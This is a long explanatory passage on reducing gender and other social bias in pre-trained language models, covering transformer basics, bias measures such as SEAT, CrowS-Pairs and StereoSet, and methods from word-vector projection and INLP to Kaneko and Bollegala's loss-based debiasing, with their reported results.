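# Debiasing pre-trained language models by changing the training loss

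## What does it mean to debias a language model during training?

A language model assigns probabilities to words. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, which sets its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. Along with grammar and facts, the model picks up stereotypes in the text, such as that doctors are men and nurses are women. Debiasing is the attempt to weaken such associations. In one family of methods, researchers take a finished model, very often BERT, which Google released in 2018, and train it further with an altered loss function. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. The altered loss includes a penalty for the stereotype and usually something to protect the rest of what the model has learned. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) uses "debiased"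 for the output of any such technique, whether or not the technique worked.

### How a transformer represents a sentence

BERT is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. Each vector is a list of numbers (768 in the standard version of BERT). The vector from the table is called a static embedding because it stays the same whatever sentence the token appears in. The network adds a second vector that marks the token's position, then passes the sum through a stack of layers (twelve in BERT).

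Each layer begins with attention, the step that brings information from other tokens into a token's vector. In outline, the output for token i is a weighted sum:

a_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

Here v_j is a transformed copy of token j's current vector. The weights α_ij add up to one, and a weight is large when the network scores token j as relevant to token i. A layer computes several of these sums in parallel, each with its own weights, and combines them. A small feedforward network then processes each token separately. The layer adds both results to the token's incoming vector, and the total is the token's hidden state at that layer and the input to the next.

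A word's hidden state takes in more context as it passes through the network's layers. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" and one that didn't cross "because it was too wide". The word "it" enters the network with the same vector both times. Attention can then draw on "chicken" in the first sentence and "road" in the second, so the hidden states for "it" become different. A word's contextual embedding is the vector the network produces for it in a particular sentence, usually taken from the top layer or the top few.

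Encoders such as BERT process a whole text at once and produce a vector for each token, using context from both its left and its right. The models behind chatbots use only the context to the left, because they generate text by predicting the next word.

### What training minimises

To predict a word, the model compares the top hidden state at that position with the embedding of every token in its vocabulary, about 30,000 of them for BERT, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. An encoder cannot learn from predicting the next word, since its attention already takes in the next word. It learns from masked language modelling instead. The training procedure picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a mask symbol. (It swaps a tenth of the chosen tokens for random words and leaves another tenth alone, so that the model does not come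 to depend on seeing the symbol.) The loss is the average negative log probability of the original tokens:

L = −(1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} log P(x_i | h_i)

M is the set of chosen positions, x_i is the original token at position i, and h_i is the top hidden state at that position. With natural logarithms, a correct word adds 0.11 to the sum if its predicted probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Next-word prediction minimises the same quantity, but computes it at every position, using only the preceding words. Both kinds of training adjust the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss.

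Fine-tuning starts from the parameters produced by this expensive first training and continues training on a smaller set of texts for a narrower purpose. To build a spam filter, for example, a developer puts a small classifier on top of the encoder and trains it on labelled messages, changing the encoder little or not at all. Fine-tuning can also continue masked language modelling on new text, as many debiasing methods do. Encoders are still used to interpret text. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes using them to classify texts, tag names and judge whether one sentence follows from another, while left-to-right models generate text.

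### Bias in a single blank

Gallegos and colleagues define social bias as "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that arises from historical and structural inequalities of power. A protected attribute is the trait that defines a group, such as gender, race or religion. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) gives the example that language models are more likely to fill the blank in "The doctor presented ____ research at the conference" with "his" than with "her".

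This happens even when training works as intended, because the loss above is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its text. If the training corpus has "his" four times as often as "her" in sentences like this one, the model minimizes the loss by giving "his" four times the probability. More training of the same kind on the same text will therefore not remove the association, so either the text or the loss has to change.

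Gandhi and colleagues hold that a perfectly debiased model would give the two pronouns equal probability when there is no further context. If the previous sentence had introduced the doctor as somebody's mother, "her" would be correct, and a model that still gave them equal probability would have lost the ability to follow a text. A debiasing method therefore has to stop the model from inferring gender from occupation, but still let it infer "her" from "mother". Choosing equal probability is also a value judgement, since one could instead ask that the model reproduce the real share of women among doctors. Gallegos and colleagues criticise much of the literature for adopting criteria like these without stating the values behind them.

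### Changing the data, the training or the output

One widely used remedy changes the training text and leaves the loss as it is. Counterfactual data augmentation copies each sentence that contains a gendered word and swaps the word, so "he is a doctor" is paired with "she is a doctor". The two sentences form a counterfactual pair. The model trains on both sentences in the two-sided version and only on the swapped copy in the one-sided version. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) continued BERT's masked language modelling on text balanced by such swaps. Their bias score for "his" against "her", computed from the model's probabilities at masked positions next to occupations, fell from 2.51 to 0.36. However, the method needs a list of word pairs for every kind of bias, and swapping words without regard to context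 produces bad grammar and false statements.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and rewrite its output. Other methods steer a trained model while it runs. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tests several of these, including a prompt that tells the model to avoid stereotypes and a procedure that subtracts a "gender direction" from its hidden states on every pass. These methods take little computation. Retraining the model takes far more, the paper notes, and also requires access to the parameters and a large dataset.

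Reducing bias by changing how the model trains is called in-processing. It takes extra computation, but the correction is stored in the model's parameters, so anyone who later uses the model gets it without adding a filter or a prompt. In practice, in-processing overlaps with data methods, because many altered losses are computed on counterfactual pairs.

### The general form of the loss

Most in-processing methods add a term to the loss:

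loss = original loss + λ × debiasing term

The debiasing term is a number computed from the model on each batch of text. It is large when the model associates neutral words with a group and small when it does not. Gallegos and colleagues classify the published versions by whether they measure this association in the model's embeddings, attention weights or predicted word probabilities. Before training, the researcher sets a coefficient λ that determines how much weight the term has relative to the rest of the loss, and when λ = 0 the method is ordinary training.

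Suppose the training text completes the doctor sentence with "his" in 80 per cent of cases and "her" in the other 20. Let p be the model's probability for "his" and 1 − p its probability for "her". Ordinary training drives p to 0.8. Suppose we then add a debiasing term, weighted by λ, equal to the squared gap between the two probabilities, (2p − 1)², which is zero when they are equal. The combined loss is smallest at p ≈ 0.60 when λ = 1 and at p ≈ 0.51 when λ = 10, and no finite λ brings p to exactly 0.5. The original loss rises from 0.50 without the debiasing term to 0.59 with λ = 1 and 0.68 with λ = 10, so λ sets how much predictive fit the training gives up for a given reduction in bias.

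In the toy case that rise is harmless, even intended, because the original loss counts the stereotype as a correct prediction. But a real model has no separate parameter for doctors' pronouns. Its hundred million parameters are shared across all predictions, so a training step that moves "his" and "her" together also moves words that have nothing to do with gender. A large λ can even favor a degenerate solution. For example, if the loss penalizes the distance between the vectors for "he" and "she", a network that maps every word to the same vector has zero penalty.

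The other term in the loss therefore matters as much as the penalty. Sometimes it is the original masked-word loss on ordinary text, which rises if the model gets worse at English. Other methods replace it with a preservation term that measures how far the model's vectors or probabilities have drifted from those of an untouched copy. A few methods don't add two terms. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, keep the masked-word loss but, within each group of sentences, concentrate it on the examples where the model does worst.

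### Three measures of bias

To tell whether debiasing has worked, researchers need a measure of bias that is independent of the penalty they trained on. Three such measures recur in the literature. All are intrinsic, meaning they are computed from the model's vectors or word probabilities. Extrinsic measures are instead based on the model's decisions in a task such as sorting job applications. Researchers dispute how closely the two kinds agree.

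The Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, compares vectors. It needs attribute words, which name a group ("he", "she"), and target words, which ought to be neutral between groups ("engineer", "nurse"). May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, adapted it from an earlier test for static embeddings by putting each word into bland templates such as "This is a …" and taking the encoder's vector for the sentence. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Let A and B be the sentences for the two groups, and T and T′ two sets of target sentences, say for stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupations. For each target sentence t, compute how much closer it lies to one group than to the other:

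s(t) = mean cosine of t with A − mean cosine of t with B

The effect size is then

d = (mean of s over T − mean of s over T′) / (standard deviation of s over T and T′ together)

A value of 0 means that the two sets of occupations lean towards the two groups equally, and a value of 1 means that their average leanings differ by one standard deviation. Papers disagree about which words to call targets. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) uses the labels as above, while May and colleagues often put the names of group members in the target sets, but the formula has the same form. In May and colleagues' test of male and female names against career and family words, the effect size was 1.74 for sentence vectors averaged from static embeddings and 0.08 for BERT. They warned against taking the low figure as evidence that BERT is unbiased, since SEAT can detect bias but cannot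 rule it out.

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) measures bias using the probabilities a language model assigns to sentences. Crowdworkers in the United States wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, with one sentence more stereotypical than the other. One pair describes an important discovery that "you wouldn't expect" from a female astrophysicist in one sentence and from a male astrophysicist in the other. After other workers checked the pairs, 1,508 remained, covering nine categories that include race, gender, religion, age and disability.

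Nangia and colleagues compare the two sentences in a pair by masking their shared words one at a time and adding up the log probabilities with which the model recovers them. The group words stay visible, because comparing their probabilities directly would favor a common name such as John over a rarer one such as Shaniqua on frequency alone. The model's score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence gets the higher total. A model free of these stereotypes should score 50. BERT scored 60.5, and two later encoders, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 64.1 and 67.0. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that next-word models can also be tested, using their ordinary log probabilities, and that the pairs closely follow American stereotypes.

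Neither test would catch a method that removed bias by wrecking the model. A network that guessed at random would score 50 on CrowS-Pairs. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, built their benchmark to expose this, by giving the model three options in place of two. For "Girls tend to be more ____ than boys" the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). A second format asks which of three sentences should follow a given one. The full set has 16,995 such triplets on gender, profession, race and religion, and yields two percentages:

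- The language modelling score (LMS) is the share of comparisons in which the model ranks a meaningful option above the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.
- The stereotype score (SS) is the share in which it ranks the stereotype above the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50.

Nadeem and colleagues wanted a single figure that would give 100 to an ideal model, 0 to one that always chose the stereotype (or always its opposite) and 50 to one that chose at random. Their combined score, ICAT, meets all of these conditions:

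ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

Gandhi and colleagues report that BERT, after ordinary fine-tuning on sentences about gender, race and religion, had an LMS of 83.78 and an SS of 59.15. The smaller of SS and 100 − SS is 40.85, so the model's ICAT was 83.78 × 40.85/50, or about 68.4. If the same model had shown no preference for stereotypes (an SS of 50), its ICAT would have equalled its LMS of 83.78.

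Near these values, moving SS one point closer to 50 raises ICAT by about 1.7, while losing one point of LMS lowers it by about 0.8. A method can therefore lose two points of LMS for each point it moves SS toward 50 and keep roughly the same ICAT. A model that picks its answers at random scores 50, while a fluent model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 75 scores only 45. Published results on StereoSet are easier to judge when LMS and SS are reported alongside ICAT. Chand and colleagues define all three for their tests of ten generative models with between one and seven billion parameters.

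## Why do corrections for static word vectors fail on contextual ones?

The first debiasing methods worked on tables of static embeddings, where a researcher can correct a word by editing one row. Every program that uses the table then gets the corrected vector. In a contextual model, the table only provides the input to the first layer, and applications mostly use the last layer's output vectors.

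### Taking gender out of a table

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word2vec, a table that gives each word a vector of 300 numbers learned from Google News articles. Differences between such vectors encode relationships between words. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", and in this table it was also roughly the same as the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

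Their method starts by finding a gender direction. They took ten pairs of attribute words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences are not parallel, partly because words have other meanings (one can "man" a station). But principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, showed that a single direction accounted for most of the variance. Call this direction g, with length 1. The gender component of a word w is the dot product w·g. To neutralise the word, the method subtracts that component and rescales the result to length 1:

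w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

This alone does not make "babysit" equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather", because those two vectors differ in more than their gender components. A further step, equalising, gives the two words in such a pair equal and opposite components along g and makes their vectors otherwise identical. Since "babysit" no longer has a component along g, its dot product with both words is then the same.

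Words such as "mother" have to keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked out 218 such words from dictionary definitions, trained a classifier to find similar ones among the table's three million entries, and neutralised every entry outside the resulting list of 6,449. They then generated 150 analogies to "she" and "he" from the table and showed each to ten American crowdworkers. The correction reduced the share that a majority judged stereotypical from 19 per cent to 6. The female counterpart of "doctor" was "nurse" in the original table and "physician" in the corrected one. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed. However, Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that much of the gender information could still be recovered from the corrected vectors.

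Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried a gentler version, which resembles the losses that later researchers used on BERT. It looks for a matrix T, applied to every vector in the table, that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

Here W holds all the word vectors, N the neutral ones and B the gender direction. The preservation term, before the plus sign, grows as the dot products between words change. The debiasing term, after it, grows with the gender components of the neutral words. With λ at 0.2, this version was less effective against stereotypes than outright projection.

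### Training the table differently

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, built the correction into the training of the table. They started from GloVe, a method that learns vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other, and reserved one coordinate of every vector for gender. Write w_g for that coordinate and w_a for all the others. Their variant, GN-GloVe, minimises

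J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

- J_G is GloVe's ordinary loss, which makes the dot products of word vectors track the logarithms of the counts.
- J_D = −|Σ_male w_g − Σ_female w_g| falls as words that are male by definition ("waiter") and female by definition ("waitress") move apart on the reserved coordinate.
- J_E = Σ_neutral (v·w_a)² penalises neutral words for any gender component in the remaining coordinates. The vector v is the average difference between male and female words there, recomputed at the start of each pass through the data.

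Anyone who wants vectors without gender can then delete the reserved coordinate.

To see whether this helped an application, Zhao and colleagues trained a coreference system, a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to. They tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous". Half the sentences fit the occupational stereotype, and the other half are the same sentences with the opposite pronoun. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the system scored 76.2 out of 100 on the stereotypical half and 46.0 on the other half, a gap of 30.2 points. GN-GloVe reduced the gap to 20.5, or 16.1 without the gender coordinate. Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection, applied to the ordinary GloVe vectors, reduced it to 15.7.

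On this test, the new training objective did no better than editing the word vectors after training, but it was better at preserving gender in words that are gendered by definition. In a task where the model had to pick the word pair most like "he" and "she", GN-GloVe chose a pair such as "waiter" and "waitress" 97.7 per cent of the time, against 84.1 per cent for the projected vectors.

### One word, many vectors

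Both remedies sort words into gendered and neutral ones, then adjust one vector per word. Neither step carries over to a contextual model. Suppose a positive gender component means "female", and the hidden state for "nurse" has a component of +0.6 in "The nurse comforted the child" and −0.2 in "The nurse restrained the patient". Subtracting the average, +0.2, from both leaves +0.4 and −0.4. A test that averages a word's vectors over many sentences would then show no bias, but the average size of the component is still 0.4, and the component has doubled in size in the second sentence.

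Even this assumes that one can subtract 0.2 directly from the hidden state, which makes the static approach look better than it is. An edit to the row for "nurse" in BERT's input table has to pass through twelve layers first, and it can change the two components by different amounts.

Sorting words into neutral and gendered ones is no easier. Suppose the same components came from "The nurse hung up her coat" and "The nurse hung up his coat". The remaining +0.4 and −0.4 would then be legitimate, and a correction should keep them. The word "nurse" is neutral by definition, but a sentence can specify the nurse's gender. *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) describes bias in these models as a function of the word and its context together.

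In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much a word's vector varies with context in BERT, the text generator GPT-2, and ELMo, an earlier model that puts two recurrent layers on top of a static layer. For each layer, he collected the vectors produced for the same word in different sentences and calculated the largest share of their variance that a single direction could explain. This share is an upper limit on how well one static vector could replace them all.

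The raw share needs correcting because hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even a random collection of them has some variance in common. After Ethayarajh subtracted this baseline, the average share was below 5 per cent in every layer of all three models. The raw share was already below 5 per cent for BERT and ELMo, but it was around 30 per cent in most layers of GPT-2 because its cone is so narrow.

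Keeping a separate vector for each sense of a word would not solve the problem either. The words "the", "of" and "to" have few senses but appear in all sorts of sentences, and their vectors were among those that varied most. Vectors also varied more in the upper layers. Ethayarajh measured overall variation, though, and the gender component of a word's vector might vary less than the rest.

### Two kinds of gender in ELMo

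In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied how ELMo represents gender after training on text with 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones. They took 400 sentences containing a gendered word, swapped the gender in each, and compared the vectors of the occupation words before and after the swap. Two directions captured most of the gender difference in ELMo, compared with one in GloVe. The first separated sentences about men from sentences about women, whatever the occupation. The second separated occupations, with "lawyer" and "developer" towards one end and "nurse" and "cashier" towards the other.

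Information about the person's gender spreads from the pronoun to the occupation word. A classifier given only ELMo's vector for the occupation word identified the person's gender correctly in 95.1 per cent of male cases and 80.6 per cent of female ones.

The bias also reached a coreference system that used ELMo's vectors alongside GloVe's. On the WinoBias sentences that can only be solved by understanding their meaning, it scored 79.1 on the stereotypical half and 49.5 on the other, a gap of 29.6 points. The same group tried two remedies:

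| Remedy | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 49.5 | 29.6 |
| Retrain the coreference system on gender-swapped text | 65.9 | 64.9 | 1.0 |
| Neutralise the GloVe vectors only | 72.6 | 57.8 | 14.3 |
| Neutralise the GloVe and ELMo vectors | 71.7 | 60.6 | 11.1 |

Retraining nearly closed the gap but lowered performance on ordinary coreference by 1.7 points. The coreference system learned not to rely on the stereotype, but ELMo itself didn't change, so the next application built on it would need retraining too.

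Zhao and colleagues neutralised ELMo by running it on each test sentence and its gender-swapped copy, then averaging the two sets of vectors, rather than using Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection. Most of the improvement in the last row of the table came from correcting the static GloVe vectors, and averaging ELMo's took off only another 3.2 points. The "nurse" example suggests why. If the word's gender component is +0.6 with "her" and −0.2 with "his", averaging gives +0.2 in both sentences. This removes the legitimate gender information that came from the pronoun and keeps the gender that came from the occupation.

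### Correcting only the input layer

A contextual model contains one static table of word vectors, at its input. Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) tried projection there in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*. Their test used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "The accountant ate a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The man ate a bagel", so an unbiased model should give the neutral answer a probability near 1. They generated about two million such pairs and averaged that probability, then projected gender out of different parts of the models. As a control, they projected out random directions.

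| Vectors corrected | Before | Gender direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.387 | 0.480 | 0.362 |
| ELMo, all three layers | 0.417 | 0.423 | 0.428 |
| ELMo, static layer only | 0.417 | 0.488 | 0.414 |
| BERT, static layer, at test time only | 0.421 | 0.396 | 0.398 |
| BERT, static layer, in fine-tuning and at test time | 0.421 | 0.516 | 0.338 |

Removing the gender direction from every layer of ELMo worked no better than removing a random direction. Dev and colleagues had found the gender direction in the contextual layers by averaging each word's vectors over a million sentences. This gave a clear enough direction, but averaging discards what the context contributes, which may be why removing the direction had so little effect on the model's inferences.

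Correcting only the static layer reduced gender bias in ELMo, and also in BERT provided that fine-tuning used the corrected vectors too. BERT's accuracy on ordinary inference stayed at 90.2 per cent. The bias was only partly removed, as the neutral probability was 0.516 and the ideal is 1. The method failed for nationality and religion. Removing a nationality direction from ELMo's static layer lowered the neutral probability on the nationality test from 0.698 to 0.624, and removing a religion direction also made the bias worse. Choosing the direction in other ways did not help. One proposed explanation is that the later layers use context to restore the bias, and do so more for nationality and religion than for gender.

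Gender bias could return in two ways after the word vectors are corrected. First, through attention, "nurse" can take on a gender from the words around it, even if its own row in the embedding matrix carries no gender information. Second, projection removes only the gender information that lies along a single direction. If gender also affects the vectors in a more complicated pattern, a later feedforward network can turn that pattern back into a direction.

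*Amnesic Probing* (2020) measured such a recovery in BERT, for parts of speech rather than gender. The experiment used projection to remove part-of-speech information from one layer, then trained probes to predict it from the layers above. When the information was removed from any of the first seven layers, these probes were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than probes on the unaltered model.

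### Projecting the final hidden states

If later layers can rebuild gender information, one option is to remove it from their output by projection, as two methods from 2020 do. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces Sent-Debias, which adapts Bolukbasi and colleagues' procedure to whole sentences. The method turns sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, a television comedy and video reviews into counterfactual pairs. It applies principal component analysis to the sentence vectors to find a small set of gender directions, then subtracts a new sentence's components along them. It omits the equalising step because nobody could list all the sentences to pair.

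When Liang and colleagues corrected BERT's sentence vectors, its average effect size on six gender tests from SEAT fell from 0.354 to 0.256. When they instead corrected its word vectors one by one and averaged them into a sentence vector, the effect size rose to 0.861. Averaging the word vectors may have raised the score by itself, so the increase is not conclusive evidence against word-level correction.

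The other method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), does not rely on a few hand-picked word pairs to find where gender is stored. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to predict gender from the vectors, projected out the direction it used, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until no linear probe could do better than guessing. After ten rounds on GloVe vectors, a new probe predicted gender with 54.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.7 per cent after removing ten directions defined by hand-picked pairs.

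They also applied INLP to BERT's last hidden state and trained a classifier to predict people's professions from about 393,000 short online biographies. For each profession, they compared the shares of men and women whom the classifier identified correctly. The typical gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and overall accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent. This took 300 probes, each of which can remove one of the vector's 768 dimensions.

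INLP hides gender only from linear probes. After 35 rounds on the GloVe vectors, a linear probe's accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85 per cent accuracy. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) later found that one well-chosen projection hides gender about as well as INLP's 35 rounds and disturbs the other relationships between words less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaced the linear probes with neural networks. *LEACE* (2023) proved that linear probes can do no better than guessing if and only if the groups have the same average vector, and derived the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. It also applied the edit to every layer in turn, so that each edit removes any linearly detectable information the previous layer rebuilt.

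*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) independently confirmed the benefit for gender but found almost none for race. On the same six SEAT tests, BERT's average effect size fell from 0.620 to 0.434 with Sent-Debias and 0.204 with INLP. (The starting figure is much higher than Liang and colleagues' 0.354 for the same version of BERT, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.) On the SEAT tests for race, BERT also started at 0.620, and scored 0.612 with Sent-Debias and 0.639 with INLP. Both methods also slightly raised its StereoSet stereotype score for race, from 57.0 to 57.8 with Sent-Debias and 57.3 with INLP.

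Projecting the output also fails to spare gender that the text states. Liang and colleagues wanted to leave sentences such as "she gave birth to me" unchanged, but found no reliable way to tell them from neutral ones, so in their applications they removed the gender directions from every sentence. The correction also leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Each time they fine-tuned BERT for a new task, its hidden states changed, and they had to estimate the gender directions again. The new estimate did not always help. After fine-tuning on a question-answering task, one SEAT effect size went from −0.087 before the projection to +0.716 after it.

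## How can the loss act on hidden states and attention?

Projection corrects BERT's output vectors but doesn't change the network. Kaneko and Bollegala instead correct the network during training. Their loss rises when the hidden state of a word like "nurse" resembles the hidden states of gendered words, and each training step adjusts the parameters that produced that hidden state. The finished model needs no gender direction at run time, and developers can fine-tune it like any other copy of BERT.

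### A penalty on every occurrence of a word

The method needs two word lists. The attribute words are the male and female words that Zhao and colleagues compiled for GN-GloVe, and the target words are stereotyped words such as "doctor" and "nurse". From a news commentary corpus, Kaneko and Bollegala extracted 11,023 sentences with a feminine word, 42,489 with a masculine word and 34,148 with a target word. They dropped sentences longer than 128 tokens, and sentences with several attribute words or several target words, which would be ambiguous.

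For each attribute word a, they averaged its hidden states at layer i over all of its sentences. Call this average v_i(a), and write h_i(t, x) for the hidden state of target word t in sentence x. The debiasing term is

L_i = Σ_t Σ_x Σ_a (v_i(a) · h_i(t, x))²

A dot product is zero when two vectors are at right angles, so the term reaches zero only when "nurse" is at right angles to "she", "he" and every other attribute word, in every sentence where "nurse" occurs. If "nurse" leans towards women in one sentence and towards men in the next, both leanings add to the penalty, whereas in an average they would cancel, and this addresses one weakness of the static methods. However, the penalty also applies when a sentence states the nurse's gender.

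The preservation term compares the model with an untouched copy, whose hidden states are h⁰:

L_reg = Σ_x Σ_w Σ_i ‖h_i(w, x) − h⁰_i(w, x)‖²

Here x runs over the sentences that contain attribute words, w over all the words in them, and i over all the layers. "She" should therefore stay feminine. The sum excludes the sentences collected for the target words, so "nurse" keeps the rest of its meaning in those sentences only because the same parameters must also work for the attribute sentences.

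The full loss is 0.2 L_i + 0.8 L_reg. Dividing by 0.8 gives L_reg + 0.25 L_i, so the debiasing term L_i has a weight of λ = 0.25. Kaneko and Bollegala tried six versions, penalising the first layer, the last layer or all layers, and either the target word alone or every word in its sentence. The whole procedure ran on a single consumer graphics card.

### Results beside a random-word baseline

Kaneko and Bollegala applied all six versions to five encoders: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT (a smaller, six-layer BERT) and ELECTRA. They measured gender bias with three SEAT tests. SEAT-6 compares how strongly male and female names are associated with words for career and family. SEAT-7 and SEAT-8 compare male and female words in the same way, SEAT-7 with mathematics and the arts, and SEAT-8 with science and the arts. To check how well the models still handled language tasks, they fine-tuned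 each model on five small tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The tasks covered sentiment, paraphrase, sentence similarity, inference and pronouns.

They also ran a control that used the same loss on all layers but drew the attribute and target words at random from the two lists combined. If the random version did as well as the real one, the choice of words would not matter. The control is imperfect because a random draw will sometimes still pair "she" with "nurse".

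The version that penalised only the target word, in all layers, did best overall. The table gives its results for three of the encoders.

| Model | Words in the loss | SEAT-6 | SEAT-7 | SEAT-8 | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none (original) | 1.04 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 75.8 |
| BERT | gendered and stereotyped | 0.68 | −0.09 | 0.60 | 74.9 |
| BERT | random | 1.16 | −0.08 | −0.29 | 75.9 |
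| RoBERTa | none (original) | 1.21 | 1.34 | 1.01 | 80.6 |
| RoBERTa | gendered and stereotyped | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 68.7 |
| RoBERTa | random | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | none (original) | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 79.2 |
| ALBERT | gendered and stereotyped | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 67.5 |
| ALBERT | random | 0.41 | 0.34 | 1.08 | 66.7 |

The evidence that the method works on BERT is weak. The average absolute effect size across the three tests is 0.68 in the original model, 0.46 after debiasing and 0.51 after the same training with random words. Training with random words gave a better result than debiasing on SEAT-8 but failed on SEAT-6. However, Kaneko and Bollegala used SEAT-6's development data to choose the learning rate, the batch size and the weights 0.2 and 0.8, so a good score on that test is partly due to the tuning.

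The choice of words clearly mattered for the other two models. RoBERTa's average effect size fell from 1.19 to 0.23, compared with 0.73 for random words, and ALBERT's fell from 0.63 to 0.12, compared with 0.61. But both models' language ability also fell sharply. RoBERTa lost 12 points on GLUE, and its accuracy on sentiment alone went from 93.8 to 78.1 per cent. This damage probably isn't the only reason for the low bias scores, because ALBERT did slightly worse on GLUE with random words and still scored 1.08 on SEAT-8.

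The control also shows that removing gender did not cause the damage. RoBERTa fell to 66.5 with random words, lower than with gendered ones. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that RoBERTa and ALBERT are more sensitive to fine-tuning and lose what they learned in pre-training. But the random version has the same form of penalty as well as the same extra training, so the control cannot show which of the two caused the damage.

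DistilBERT and ELECTRA kept their GLUE scores, but their bias scores improved little overall. ELECTRA had little measured bias to begin with. DistilBERT improved on SEAT-6, but its other two effect sizes changed sign. SEAT-7 went from 0.31 to −0.83, much further from zero, and SEAT-8 went from 0.74 to −0.66, nearly as far from zero as before. The paper's count of statistically significant effects does not capture such reversals. In one version of BERT, it marks an effect of 0.47 as significant and one of −1.18 as not significant, which is consistent with a test that detects only bias in the stereotypical direction.

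### Which layers, and which words

Penalising only BERT's first layer left its effect sizes at 0.88, 0.33 and 0.86, hardly different from the original model's. This fits the earlier finding that the upper layers can rebuild information missing from a lower one. Penalising only the last layer gave effect sizes of 1.02, −1.18 and 0.47.

Kaneko and Bollegala also ran the SEAT tests on every layer and averaged the scores. With all layers penalised, BERT averaged 0.44, 0.25 and 0.46 on the three tests, slightly better on two of them than when only the first or last layer was penalised. The difference was larger for ALBERT, which averaged 0.24 on SEAT-8 with all layers penalised, 0.60 with only the last and 0.95 with only the first. Even the best version of ALBERT kept some of the bias in its lower layers, since its SEAT-7 score was 0.02 at the top layer but averaged 0.48 over all layers.

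Extending the penalty to every word in the sentence usually made things worse. It raised SEAT-6 to 1.13 and cut the GLUE average to 69.9 when applied to all layers of BERT, and it raised both SEAT-6 and SEAT-8 above 1.5 when applied to the last layer alone. Kaneko and Bollegala explain that penalizing only the target word corrects it more directly than spreading the correction over the whole sentence.

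### The same loss on an inference task

SEAT compares vectors, which the loss was designed to move, so a test based on the model's decisions is more informative. Kaneko and Bollegala fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a large inference dataset, and then repeated Dev and colleagues' inference test, in which the unbiased answer is always "neutral".

| BERT version | Accuracy on MNLI | Average neutral probability | Neutral is the top answer | Neutral probability at least 0.7 |
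|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.8 | 82.3 | 96.4 | 83.2 |
| Dev and colleagues' projection, first layer | 80.8 | 85.5 | 97.3 | 88.3 |
| Loss with gendered and stereotyped words | 80.7 | 87.8 | 96.8 | 89.3 |
| Loss with random words | 80.5 | 85.8 | 96.4 | 87.0 |

(All figures are percentages. The original BERT starts much higher here than the 0.421 that Dev and colleagues reported, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.)

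The new loss raised the average neutral probability by 5.5 points and barely reduced accuracy. But random words raised it by 3.5 points, nearly two-thirds as much, which leaves 2 points for the choice of words. Kaneko and Bollegala don't report how much results varied between training runs, so it is hard to know how much a 2-point gap means. Random words also did slightly better than projection on this measure, but projection was ahead on the share of cases in which "neutral" was the top answer, though all four versions were above 96 per cent.

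### What "he" and "she" have in common

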